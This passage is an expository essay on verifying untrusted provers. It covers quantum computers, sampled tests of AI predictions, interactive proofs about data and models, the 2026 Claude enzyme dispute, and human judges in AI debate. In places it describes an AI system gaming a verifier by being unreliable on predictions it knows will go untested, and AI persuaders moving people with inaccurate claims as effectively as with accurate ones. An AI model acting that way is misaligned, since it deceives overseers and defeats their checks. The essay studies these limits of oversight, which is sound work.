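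*Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run on eight ions. The computation being checked was a single operation on one qubit, set by an angle. With a perfect device, the verifier could have confirmed a "yes" for angles up to about 39 degrees, but noise reduced that limit to about 11. The experiment had no real security, because its functions had only four possible inputs, so anyone could find the claws. Even so, the verification required considerably more precise operations than the computation.

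### A correct answer and a quantum device

"This answer is correct" is a mathematical claim. A quantum circuit is a list of operations that can be written as matrices, and the claim is about the result of multiplying them. It would be true even if nobody had ever built a quantum computer. A classical machine with an ingenious method could also pass Mahadev's protocol, and its answer would be just as correct. Fetzer doubted that a proof could guarantee what a physical machine will do, but the verifier in Mahadev's protocol checks each answer, so she doesn't need to know how the device works. If the computation simulates a molecule, a chemist still has to find out whether the equations fit the real molecule.

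Passing a test supports the physical claim that a device is quantum only if no classical device could have passed in the time allowed. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) defines a *proof of quantumness* as a protocol that an honest quantum device almost always passes and that any efficient classical device has a negligible chance of passing. If the device is in another building, the verifier learns from a pass only that something quantum helped produce the replies.

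Nobody has proved without an unproved assumption that such a protocol exists. Such a proof would also show that classical computers cannot solve some problems in PSPACE in polynomial time, which has been an open question for decades. *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) avoids the assumption, but only by comparing quantum devices with classical circuits limited in depth, the number of successive steps.

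Claws provide a proof of quantumness if finding them is hard for classical computers. In the example with modulus 15, suppose a device commits to the output 4. Its inputs, 2 and 7, are 010 and 111 in binary. The verifier may ask for one of them or for a string of digits from a Hadamard measurement. The inputs differ in the first and third digits, so the string should have an even number of 1s in those places. A quantum device can answer either question. A classical device that has only the input 2 has to guess the string, because the places that matter depend on both inputs.

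If a classical device could reliably answer both questions, somebody could save its memory after it sent the output, ask one question, restore the memory and ask the other. They would then have one input and a fact about how it differs from the other input, and for suitable functions no efficient classical method can find both. This does not work on a quantum device, because the first measurement destroys the superposition and quantum mechanics forbids copying it beforehand.

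In *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021) ran two tests of this kind on a trapped-ion computer, using up to 11 qubits and 145 operations. They had to measure some ions partway through the computation without disturbing the others, so they split the chain of ions and moved the pieces about half a millimetre apart.

One test used learning with errors. If p is the probability of passing the first kind of question and q that of passing the second, a classical device facing a large enough problem cannot get p + 2q noticeably above 2. A device that always has one input and guesses the rest reaches exactly 2, while a perfect quantum device reaches 3. The ions exceeded the classical limit by more than six standard deviations in every case. The other test used squaring and added a final round that resembles a Bell test, except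 that cryptography, rather than distance, keeps the necessary information from the device. There the ions exceeded the limit by more than four standard deviations for every modulus except 21, which needed the longest circuit.

But these limits apply only to problems too large for a classical computer to solve, and 21 is easy to factor. The experiment showed that the protocol works on real hardware, but a classical computer could also have passed the test by finding the claws. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a test no classical computer could pass would need about 1,600 qubits.

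### Certified random numbers

Liu, Shaydulin and their colleagues used a larger device and a time limit to generate random numbers that a customer could trust even if the supplier was dishonest. A classical computer's output is determined by its input, but the result of a quantum measurement is unpredictable. A customer who knows that a quantum computer produced the replies therefore also knows that they contain some fresh randomness.

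She sends random quantum circuits to the supplier, who must run each one and promptly return a 56-bit string. Each circuit makes some strings more likely than others. Later she picks some of the replies at random and uses supercomputers to calculate how likely each one was. She averages these probabilities and scales the result so that a perfect device scores about 1 and a device that returns strings unrelated to the circuits scores about 0.

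The supplier's 56-qubit computer, made by Quantinuum, returned 30,010 valid strings in an average of 2.154 seconds each. To pass, it had to take no more than 2.2 seconds on average and score at least 0.3. It scored 0.32 on the 1,522 strings checked. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed 100.3 seconds to simulate one circuit and, at that rate, about 42 hours to check the sample.

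From this they certified 71,313 bits of randomness against a cheat with four times Frontier's computing power. The certification required only that at least 1,297 of the strings, about 4 percent, came from a quantum computer. They also assumed that for each circuit the cheat either used a quantum computer honestly or simulated the circuit with the best methods known at the time. Against a cheat with six times Frontier's power, the certified amount rounds to zero at the same level of security.

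The check also takes too much computation to scale up. According to *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025), the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, while protocols with efficient checks need longer computations than near-term devices can run. A circuit must be hard enough that nobody can simulate it in two seconds but easy enough that the customer can simulate it later.

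### How classical simulation eroded the early claims

In 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit processor had sampled from a random circuit in 200 seconds, and estimated that a classical computer would need 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that other researchers soon estimated a supercomputer could do the task in about two and a half days. Better methods then brought the actual time on graphics processors down to days, hours and minutes, and eventually produced better samples in less time than the experiment. The 10,000-year estimate was for one particular algorithm and did not account for algorithms that had not yet been invented.

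Google's 2025 "Quantum Echoes" experiment measured a definite number instead of collecting random strings. The processor ran a circuit forwards, disturbed a qubit, ran the circuit backwards, and then repeated the sequence. A measurement showed how the disturbance had spread. The review *Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports that on 65 qubits each circuit took 2.1 hours, compared with an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer. Another quantum computer could repeat the measurement and should get the same number. Agreement would be good evidence that the number did not come from a fault in one machine, but it would not prove that no faster classical method exists.

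In April 2026, *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) ruled out one more way to simulate the experiment. But in November, Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, gave an efficient method for typical circuits whose qubits lie on a line. Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, and it is not yet known whether a similar method exists for grids.

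In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), Martiel, Chung and colleagues at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to make the quality of the samples easier to check. They started with a circuit made of *Clifford gates*, a set of operations that classical computers can simulate efficiently. This let them measure the circuit's *fidelity*, which is 1 when the device produces exactly the intended state. They used extra qubits to check for errors and kept only the runs with no detected errors, about one in 2,600. They then added *T gates*, which make the circuit hard to simulate, only where these wouldn't disturb the checks. For a circuit with 64 qubits and 314 T gates, they calculated that the fidelity was at least 0.349.

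This certificate is useful to people who run their own quantum computer, but it doesn't protect them from a dishonest supplier. It relies on assumptions about the noise and assumes that the T gates add no errors. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the device. They point to schemes that avoid this dependence by hiding a secret in the circuit, but Qiu and colleagues note that other researchers broke the first such scheme by extracting its secret.

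IBM announced the work on 30 July 2026 with an earlier, 70-qubit circuit. In the University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer*, IBM's research director, Jay Gambetta, said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". Other researchers soon simulated that circuit in about 159 hours of graphics-processor time by exploiting the arrangement of its qubits in a line. The original team then moved to the 64-qubit circuit, arranged in a ring. By November, Qiu and colleagues had matched or beaten IBM's processor on that circuit and on an older one with 70 qubits and no T gates.

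| Circuit | Measure | IBM's processor | Eight graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates | Fidelity | 0.37 | Exact, apart from rounding |
| 70 qubits, no T gates | Time for 1,726 samples | 1,950 seconds | 1,265 seconds |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | Fidelity | At least 0.349 | At least 0.908 |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | Time for 1,389 samples | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |

The checks had made the 64-qubit circuit easier to simulate. They cover the early part of the circuit so densely that T gates fit almost only near the end, where they add little to the computing needed for a simulation. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers. The experimenters replied with a new circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half. It is beyond the methods Qiu and colleagues used, but it has fewer checks, and its certified fidelity is only 0.162. The experimenters do not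 think that every such scheme has to trade difficulty of simulation against verification.

These simulations refuted the claim that no classical computer could do the job, but they supported the claim that IBM's processor had done it properly. The classical results for the first 70-qubit circuit agreed with the team's own estimate of its fidelity. On the 64-qubit circuit, the hardware scored 0.39 in a test like the one for random numbers, which is consistent with a fidelity of at least 0.349. Measuring the processor could not have revealed the experimenters' error, because the error was about what other people's computers could do.

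As of November 2026, IBM's new circuit and Google's two-dimensional echoes were still candidates for tasks beyond classical computers. Neither has an efficient test that would convince someone who distrusts the device.

### Why this case is unusually tractable

Quantum mechanics assigns an exact probability to every output of a circuit. People can therefore state precisely what the device should do, and the statement matches what they intend because they wrote the circuit themselves. A forecast of how long a new alloy will last in a turbine has no such definition, so engineers first have to decide what counts as failure and which conditions matter.

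When a verifier challenges a quantum computer, its replies come from the physical process she wants to know about, just as the warhead inspectors' neutrons pass through the warhead itself. If she questions an AI system about the alloy, the replies come from a computer rather than from the alloy, so they can be consistent with one another and still describe a metal that doesn't exist.

In Mahadev's protocol, the verifier needs little computation to produce as many new challenges as she likes, each with a trapdoor that lets her check the reply. A metallurgist has no equivalent for alloys, because she can know a sample's strength when the AI system doesn't only if she has made the sample and broken it. A single test of how metal wears out may also take months, whereas the random-number experiment collected its 30,010 strings in about 18 hours of machine time.

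Finally, the sceptic's alternative explanation, that a classical computer produced the replies, is unusually precise. Computer scientists can define a classical computer exactly and study what it can do, yet they have still misjudged its abilities several times. When a drug trial succeeds, the alternative explanations include chance, biased selection of patients and causes nobody has thought of, and no assumption about the hardness of lattice problems rules them out.

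Aharonov and Vazirani suggested that interactive experiments might one day test other highly complex systems, but left the question open. The best candidates are probably systems that can be prepared in a chosen state and queried repeatedly, and for which existing theory specifies how the responses must be related. Most systems in biology and economics don't meet these conditions.

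## Checking scientific predictions by experiments on a sample

A metallurgist can check an AI system's prediction of an alloy's strength by making the alloy and pulling it until it breaks, without understanding how the system arrived at the prediction. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because they could see that it worked. An experimentalist can therefore accept most of what the sceptics said about formal proof and reply that science has seldom depended on it. People can test some of a theory's consequences even if nobody can follow the theory.

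Checking predictions by experiment requires less of an AI system than debate does, since in debate the system must give reasons that a person could judge. But experiments are slow and expensive. If the system makes a million predictions, people can test only a few, and must decide what to infer about the rest.

### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the system predicts the breaking strength of a million possible alloys. The verifier can proceed in four steps.

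1. The system writes down every prediction, with the test conditions and the margin of error that counts as a success.
2. It commits to the list by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole file. Any later change to the file would change the fingerprint.
3. Only then does the verifier draw random numbers and use them to pick 300 predictions.
4. A laboratory makes and tests those 300 alloys, and the verifier counts the failures.

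If the system had access to the sample before committing to its predictions, it could analyze those 300 alloys carefully and guess the others, and if it could commit after the experiments, it could copy the results.

When a share p of the predictions is wrong, a random sample of n predictions contains no wrong ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 4.9 percent. So if all 300 alloys pass, the verifier can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such samples. This holds almost regardless of how long the list is, even for a billion predictions.

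| Clean checks | Error rate supported with 95 percent confidence | Wrong predictions still possible in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10 percent | About 95,000 |
| 300 | Below about 1 percent | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1 percent | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01 percent | About 100 |

If one prediction in 10,000 is wrong, a verifier who checks 300 will find no errors 97 percent of the time. If only one of the million predictions is wrong, the verifier would have to test 950,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

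Sum-check detects false claims much better than testing a sample of predictions does, because one lie forces the prover into further lies. A false prediction about one alloy doesn't affect the other predictions, so the verifier finds it only by testing that alloy. The protocols that check a random sample of human answers have the same weakness.

A high error rate may not matter to someone searching for one good alloy who will test it before using it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that its models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Most of the individual designs failed, though the 22 to 35 percent that worked exceeded the 10 to 15 percent that the company calls typical. CAS, a scientific information service, describes a project in which researchers synthesised nearly 300 virus genomes designed by AI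 and got 16 working viruses. A mixture of these killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the designs were based. In both projects the failures did little harm because laboratory tests exposed them. Sampling is harder to rely on when people intend to act on untested predictions.

### Blind tests of protein structures

Biologists have run something close to this procedure since 1994. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take years. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect proteins whose shapes have not been published but which laboratories have already found or soon will. Competing teams receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and must submit a predicted shape before the real one is published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory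 results.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results. One team that had spent a decade trying to interpret its X-ray measurements of a protein did so in half an hour using AlphaFold's prediction. Nobody can follow the network's calculation the way they can follow a proof, but the contest gave biologists strong grounds for using AlphaFold's predictions.

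However, the contest's organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories can solve, rather than a random sample, so proteins with no fixed shape are rarer in the contest than in nature. DeepMind has since published predictions for over 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had solved. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, which helps users decide what to test. But in 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray measurements and found that even some of those rated most reliable were wrong in places.

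### Errors that random checks miss

Laboratories prefer quick tests to slow ones. Suppose 100,000 of the million predictions are about how alloys hold up after ten years of use, and the verifier samples only from the other 900,000. All 300 sampled predictions could pass even if every ten-year prediction were false. She can avoid this by sampling each kind of prediction separately, but then she has to wait ten years for some of the results.

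Researchers often avoid the wait by testing something that can be measured sooner and usually accompanies the outcome, but this can fail badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

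AI systems that carry out research also make more errors where checking is harder. In late 2025, the developers of one such system, Kosmos, had outside scientists judge 102 statements from its reports, and the scientists found 79.4 percent of them accurate. The figure was 85.5 percent for statements about data analysis and 82.1 percent for statements from the literature, but only 57.9 percent for those that interpreted or combined results. Someone who rechecked only the data analyses would have overestimated the accuracy of the interpretations. Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on five, each with an independent 79.4 percent chance of being accurate, the chance that all five are accurate is about 32 percent.

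Earlier that year Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI. Coding errors caused 5 of its 12 experiments to fail, and it labelled some well-known ideas as new. The mislabelled ideas are harder to notice than a crashed program because only someone who knows the field will recognise them as old.

Sometimes people can replace an unreliable step with a dedicated program instead of checking it, though no such program exists for deciding what a surprising result means. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several AI research agents to fetch genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build reliable datasets, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when the team gave the agents a retrieval program.

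Random selection also fails if the AI system can tell in advance which predictions the verifier will never test. If her furnace reaches only 1,500 degrees and the system has this information, it can make unreliable predictions about every alloy that needs more heat. To prevent this, she must give every prediction some chance of selection and be able to carry out any test selected. Even then, the result applies only to the list the system committed to. Its next list may be less reliable, so she has to sample each new list.

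The error rate also gives every error equal weight. Suppose 1,000 of the million predictions would each cost 10 million dollars if wrong, and the rest would each cost 100 dollars. A random sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including any of the expensive predictions. Auditors have the same problem with invoices and solve it by sampling them in proportion to their value. If the verifier sampled predictions in proportion to what an error would cost, about 99 percent of her checks would fall on the expensive ones. If all 300 passed, she could say with 95 percent confidence that the wrong predictions account for less than about 1 percent of the total amount at stake, or roughly 100 million dollars.

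That could still mean ten serious errors. If even one would be intolerable, she has to test all 1,000. Somebody also has to estimate how serious each error would be, and an error whose consequences nobody foresaw will probably be grouped with the minor ones.

Some predictions are about events that happen once. An AI system might predict that releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth without disrupting the monsoon. Nobody can test this on a sample of Earths, because there is only one, but people can test the same theory on related events. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 and released such particles, James Hansen and his colleagues predicted that the world would temporarily cool by about half a degree Celsius, and it did. This is good evidence about one eruption, but a programme lasting decades might have effects that a single eruption is too brief to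 produce, some of which might be irreversible.

### Failed tests and background assumptions

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction about an alloy follows from a theory of metals together with assumptions about the test, for instance that the ingredients were pure and that the gauge was accurate. If the alloy breaks earlier than predicted, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that people can keep believing any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

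Blaming an assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 he proposed another unknown planet. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

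Blind tests can run into the same difficulty. AlphaFold scored poorly on one protein in the 2020 contest, but later analysis indicated that the laboratory's published shape was wrong and that AlphaFold's prediction fitted the raw measurements better.

An AI system that attributes a failed prediction to an impure sample may therefore be right. But if it can have any failed test removed, it can pass with almost any error rate, just as discarded rounds let classical devices pass a Bell test. The verifier should decide beforehand which faults invalidate a test, and have someone who doesn't know whether the prediction succeeded check for them.

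She can also add alloys whose strength she already knows to the sample. If the laboratory gets 1 percent of these wrong, its mistakes should cause about 3 failures in 300. If 12 predictions fail, laboratory mistakes are very unlikely to have caused them all. This assumes that the laboratory handles new alloys as well as familiar ones, which may be false if, say, a new alloy reacts with the furnace lining.

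A false assumption can also make a wrong prediction pass an experimental test. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, an AI-guided robotic laboratory, had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Software identified the products by comparing their X-ray patterns with those expected for the predicted materials. The following year Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reanalyzed the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. In their view, two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal at random. The predictions were based on the assumption that each element has its own positions.

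The project's leaders defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. How well it tested the predictions, however, depended on the software that read the patterns. A few good chemists found the mistake by examining the data differently. Testing another thousand materials with the same software would probably have repeated the mistake each time.

### Interactive proofs about distributions

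In all these tests, the AI system only supplies predictions. An interactive proof would also let the verifier question the system, which for some claims about data greatly reduces how many observations she needs.

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of interactive proofs about an unknown *distribution*, meaning the probability of each possible value of something. An untrusted prover, who knows much more about the distribution than the verifier does, claims that it has some property. The verifier can draw random samples from the distribution but cannot read it directly.

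Suppose a country has 10,000 districts of equal population, and an AI system claims that 90 percent of the cases of a disease are in just 100 of them. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads she sends the system the district of a randomly chosen patient, and on tails she sends a randomly chosen district. The system must then say how she chose the district. If its claim is true, it can be right more than 94 percent of the time by answering "patient" when the district is one of the 100 and "random" otherwise. If cases are spread evenly across the districts, both methods pick every district with equal probability, so even a superintelligent system will be right only half the time.

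The verifier might ask 20 times and require at least 16 correct answers. A system that can locate such clusters will pass more than 99 percent of the time. If the cases are spread evenly, any system will pass only about 0.6 percent of the time. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the cases are not evenly spread, though it doesn't confirm the exact figure of 90 percent. The verifier needs data on only about ten patients. The method resembles the 1985 protocol in which the prover had to distinguish squares from non-squares.

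Canonne, Polgar and colleagues prove in *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) that verifying claims of this type takes only a constant number of samples, however many possible values there are. Verifying the opposite claim, that a distribution is close to even, takes many more samples. The table gives the order of growth for k possible values, with figures for a million values that ignore constant factors.

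| Claim | Samples without a prover | Verifier's samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution is far from even | k/log k, about 72,000 | Constant |
| The distribution is close to even | k/log k, about 72,000 | √k, about 1,000 |

A prover cannot reduce the last figure further. Without a prover, telling a perfectly even distribution from one that is far from even takes about √k samples. The verifier knows exactly what a perfectly even distribution looks like, so she could work out an honest prover's replies herself. If a protocol needed fewer samples, she could run it without the prover, which would contradict the √k minimum.

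In comments on Chiesa and Gur's paper, Oded Goldreich notes that a written proof without interaction can reduce the number of samples at most quadratically, for example from a million to a thousand. Interaction can save exponentially more, but only if the verifier keeps her coin flips secret. Secrecy makes no difference to what she can verify about strings, but the disease example depends on it, because a system that saw the coin would always answer correctly.

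Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum extended the theory to many other properties, such as how many different values occur. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* also requires that an honest prover can produce the proof in polynomial time, so that a real machine might do it. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) studies protocols that are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (2025), Biswas, Bun and colleagues study protocols in which the verifier can ask for random samples from a part of the range that she chooses.

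Unlike sum-check, these results are about the physical world, but only because the verifier has trustworthy random samples from it. If hospitals record only the patients who can reach them, the recorded cases may cluster around hospitals even though the disease doesn't. Canonne and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect every buyer of a dataset to hold √k samples of it already. When a few samples are enough, the seller could commit to the dataset and then reveal a few randomly chosen records. This shows the records belong to the seller's dataset, but a seller who invented the whole dataset would also pass.

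### Interactive proofs about learned models

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied similar ideas to machine learning in 2021. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), they aimed to let a verifier check the results of an untrusted learner without repeating the training. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the claim to be proved as "probably approximately correct", a standard term in learning theory.

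The verifier can easily estimate how often a model is wrong by testing it on a few hundred random cases. It is harder to check that no other model of the same kind would do much better, because there may be infinitely many such models.

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has an infection if her temperature is at or above some cut-off, and it is wrong for 11 percent of patients. The AI system that trained it claims that no cut-off would be wrong for fewer than 10 percent. As evidence, it states that 10 percent of all patients are infected but have a temperature below 37.5 degrees, and that another 10 percent are uninfected but have a temperature of at least 38. Any cut-off of 37.5 or more misses all the patients in the first group, and any lower cut-off wrongly flags all the patients in the second. The verifier only has to check the two percentages on a random sample of patients to know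 that every cut-off has an error rate of about 10 percent or more.

For models with many cut-offs, the four researchers showed that verification takes roughly the square root of the number of examples that learning takes. In another of their protocols, the prover has to choose which cases to have labelled, while the verifier needs only random ones. But they found a class of models for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning, so a prover does not always help. The guarantee covers only patients like those in the sample. If a new strain caused no fever, the cut-off would be useless, though the proof would still be correct.

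### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the system as "reminiscent of CRISPR", a bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. The announcement made several claims that need very different kinds of evidence.

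*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. AI agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One report described an unusual enzyme with a partner gene and, beside them, a piece of DNA that repeats 3 to 21 times.

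Anyone with the DNA sequence can confirm that the repeats exist, because this is a claim about a string. Claims about what the DNA does require experiments. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules. In published data from one virus, these molecules made up to 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those molecules.

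Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results very interesting but said that they do not demonstrate gene editing. Further experiments could settle whether the mechanism edits genes, but they would not show how reliable the agents are, since one promising report out of 19 is little evidence about the other 18. To estimate the agents' reliability, Anthropic would have to test a random sample drawn from all the reports, including the uninteresting ones.

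The claim that the system was new is harder to test, because it is true only if nobody had found it before. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across them in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His team had not published its findings, but he had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for work. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, said many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

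Both sides could be right about the enzymes, since a few laboratories can know about a discovery before anyone publishes it. They disagree more sharply about whether Claude found the system by itself. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite transcripts in which Claude notices the repeats while reading the DNA. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the search, but they do not show what the model had learned in training or how much the scientists' own knowledge shaped their instructions. The Irish Times notes that the scientists did not publish the exact prompts. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

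Experiments on the enzyme cannot show whether an AI agent discovered it alone, because the enzyme would behave the same way whoever found it. Outsiders would need to see the prompts and the training data to check. A better test of whether AI agents can make discoveries alone would follow CASP's example. Laboratories could set aside unpublished findings that they had never entered into an AI system. The organisers could then give the agents the raw data and record how many of those findings the agents reached.

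## Whether human value judgements can be the part that is trusted

A laboratory can find out whether an enzyme edits genes, but no instrument measures whether a contract clause is unfair, or whether a cheaper way of running a plant is worth the extra risk to its neighbours. A protocol that reaches such a question has to ask a person, and whatever it certifies then rests on the answer. The answers need four properties:

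- They are stable. The same question gets the same answer in different words or a month later.
- The prover cannot shift them except by giving good reasons.
- They are accurate on the small questions the protocol actually asks, which may be unlike the questions people usually face.
- Correct small answers add up to a correct answer to the large question.

Most of the theorems treat the person as an oracle and take these properties for granted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead makes the person the verifier, who may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Whoever applies the theory has to supply both rates, which requires studying people.

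### Stable answers

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, and under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose A.

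If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently depending on the wording. A prover who writes the questions could then get either answer from a majority. The verifier can ask each question in both wordings and discard the answers that conflict, but she has to know which changes of wording matter. She also ends up with no answer to the questions that people answer least consistently.

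People also differ from one another. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it paid contractors to compare AI-written answers. Any two of them agreed about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. This figure has at least two possible explanations. Each contractor might give the usual answer 84 percent of the time and slip at random otherwise, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A majority of several contractors would then settle most comparisons. Or the contractors might agree completely on 46 percent of the comparisons and split into two equal camps on the rest, in which case a small panel's verdict on a divisive question would depend on who was on the panel.

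### Answers that a prover can shift

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far an AI system can move people's opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuaders included AI systems and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

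Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost to it. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. The limit also cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. In a later experiment with real money, AI increased donations to a charity by about 21 pence in the pound, while professional fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence.

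The most worrying result for a protocol is that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was wrong.

These conversations resemble a protocol with one prover more than a debate, because nobody argued the other side. Policy proposals also have no agreed right answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. A protocol can limit how much a prover writes, but slowing the AI down only reduced its persuasiveness to that of the coached debaters, who still shifted people's views by nearly 10 points.

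### Debates before human judges

An opponent who points out false claims might protect the judge from them. In an encouraging early experiment in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue about stories that human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. But the debaters could quote from the stories, which gave the judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found, using AI judges, that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when no information was hidden from the judge.

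Later experiments considered judges' prior beliefs. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and reported that debate led to more accurate judgements than advice from a single AI system. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of their judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single AI adviser that argued for the false statement half the time, there was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

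So debate corrected some false beliefs that a single adviser did not. But about two in five judges still chose the false statement after the debate, and guessing would have been right half the time. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Both accuracies are far too low for a protocol that needs 99 percent. Among AI judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. The AI results matter because developers would use models in place of human judges in most training debates.

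Judges may do worse when they know the answer given by a generally reliable AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers questions on law, surgery and an invented language, together with answers from an older model, GPT-4. The freelancers knew that most of these answers were right, and spent about 20 minutes checking each one online. They became more confident even in wrong answers, though their confidence rose less than it did for right ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model's answer. Their final accuracy was 73 to 74 percent, while accepting every answer would have given 75 percent.

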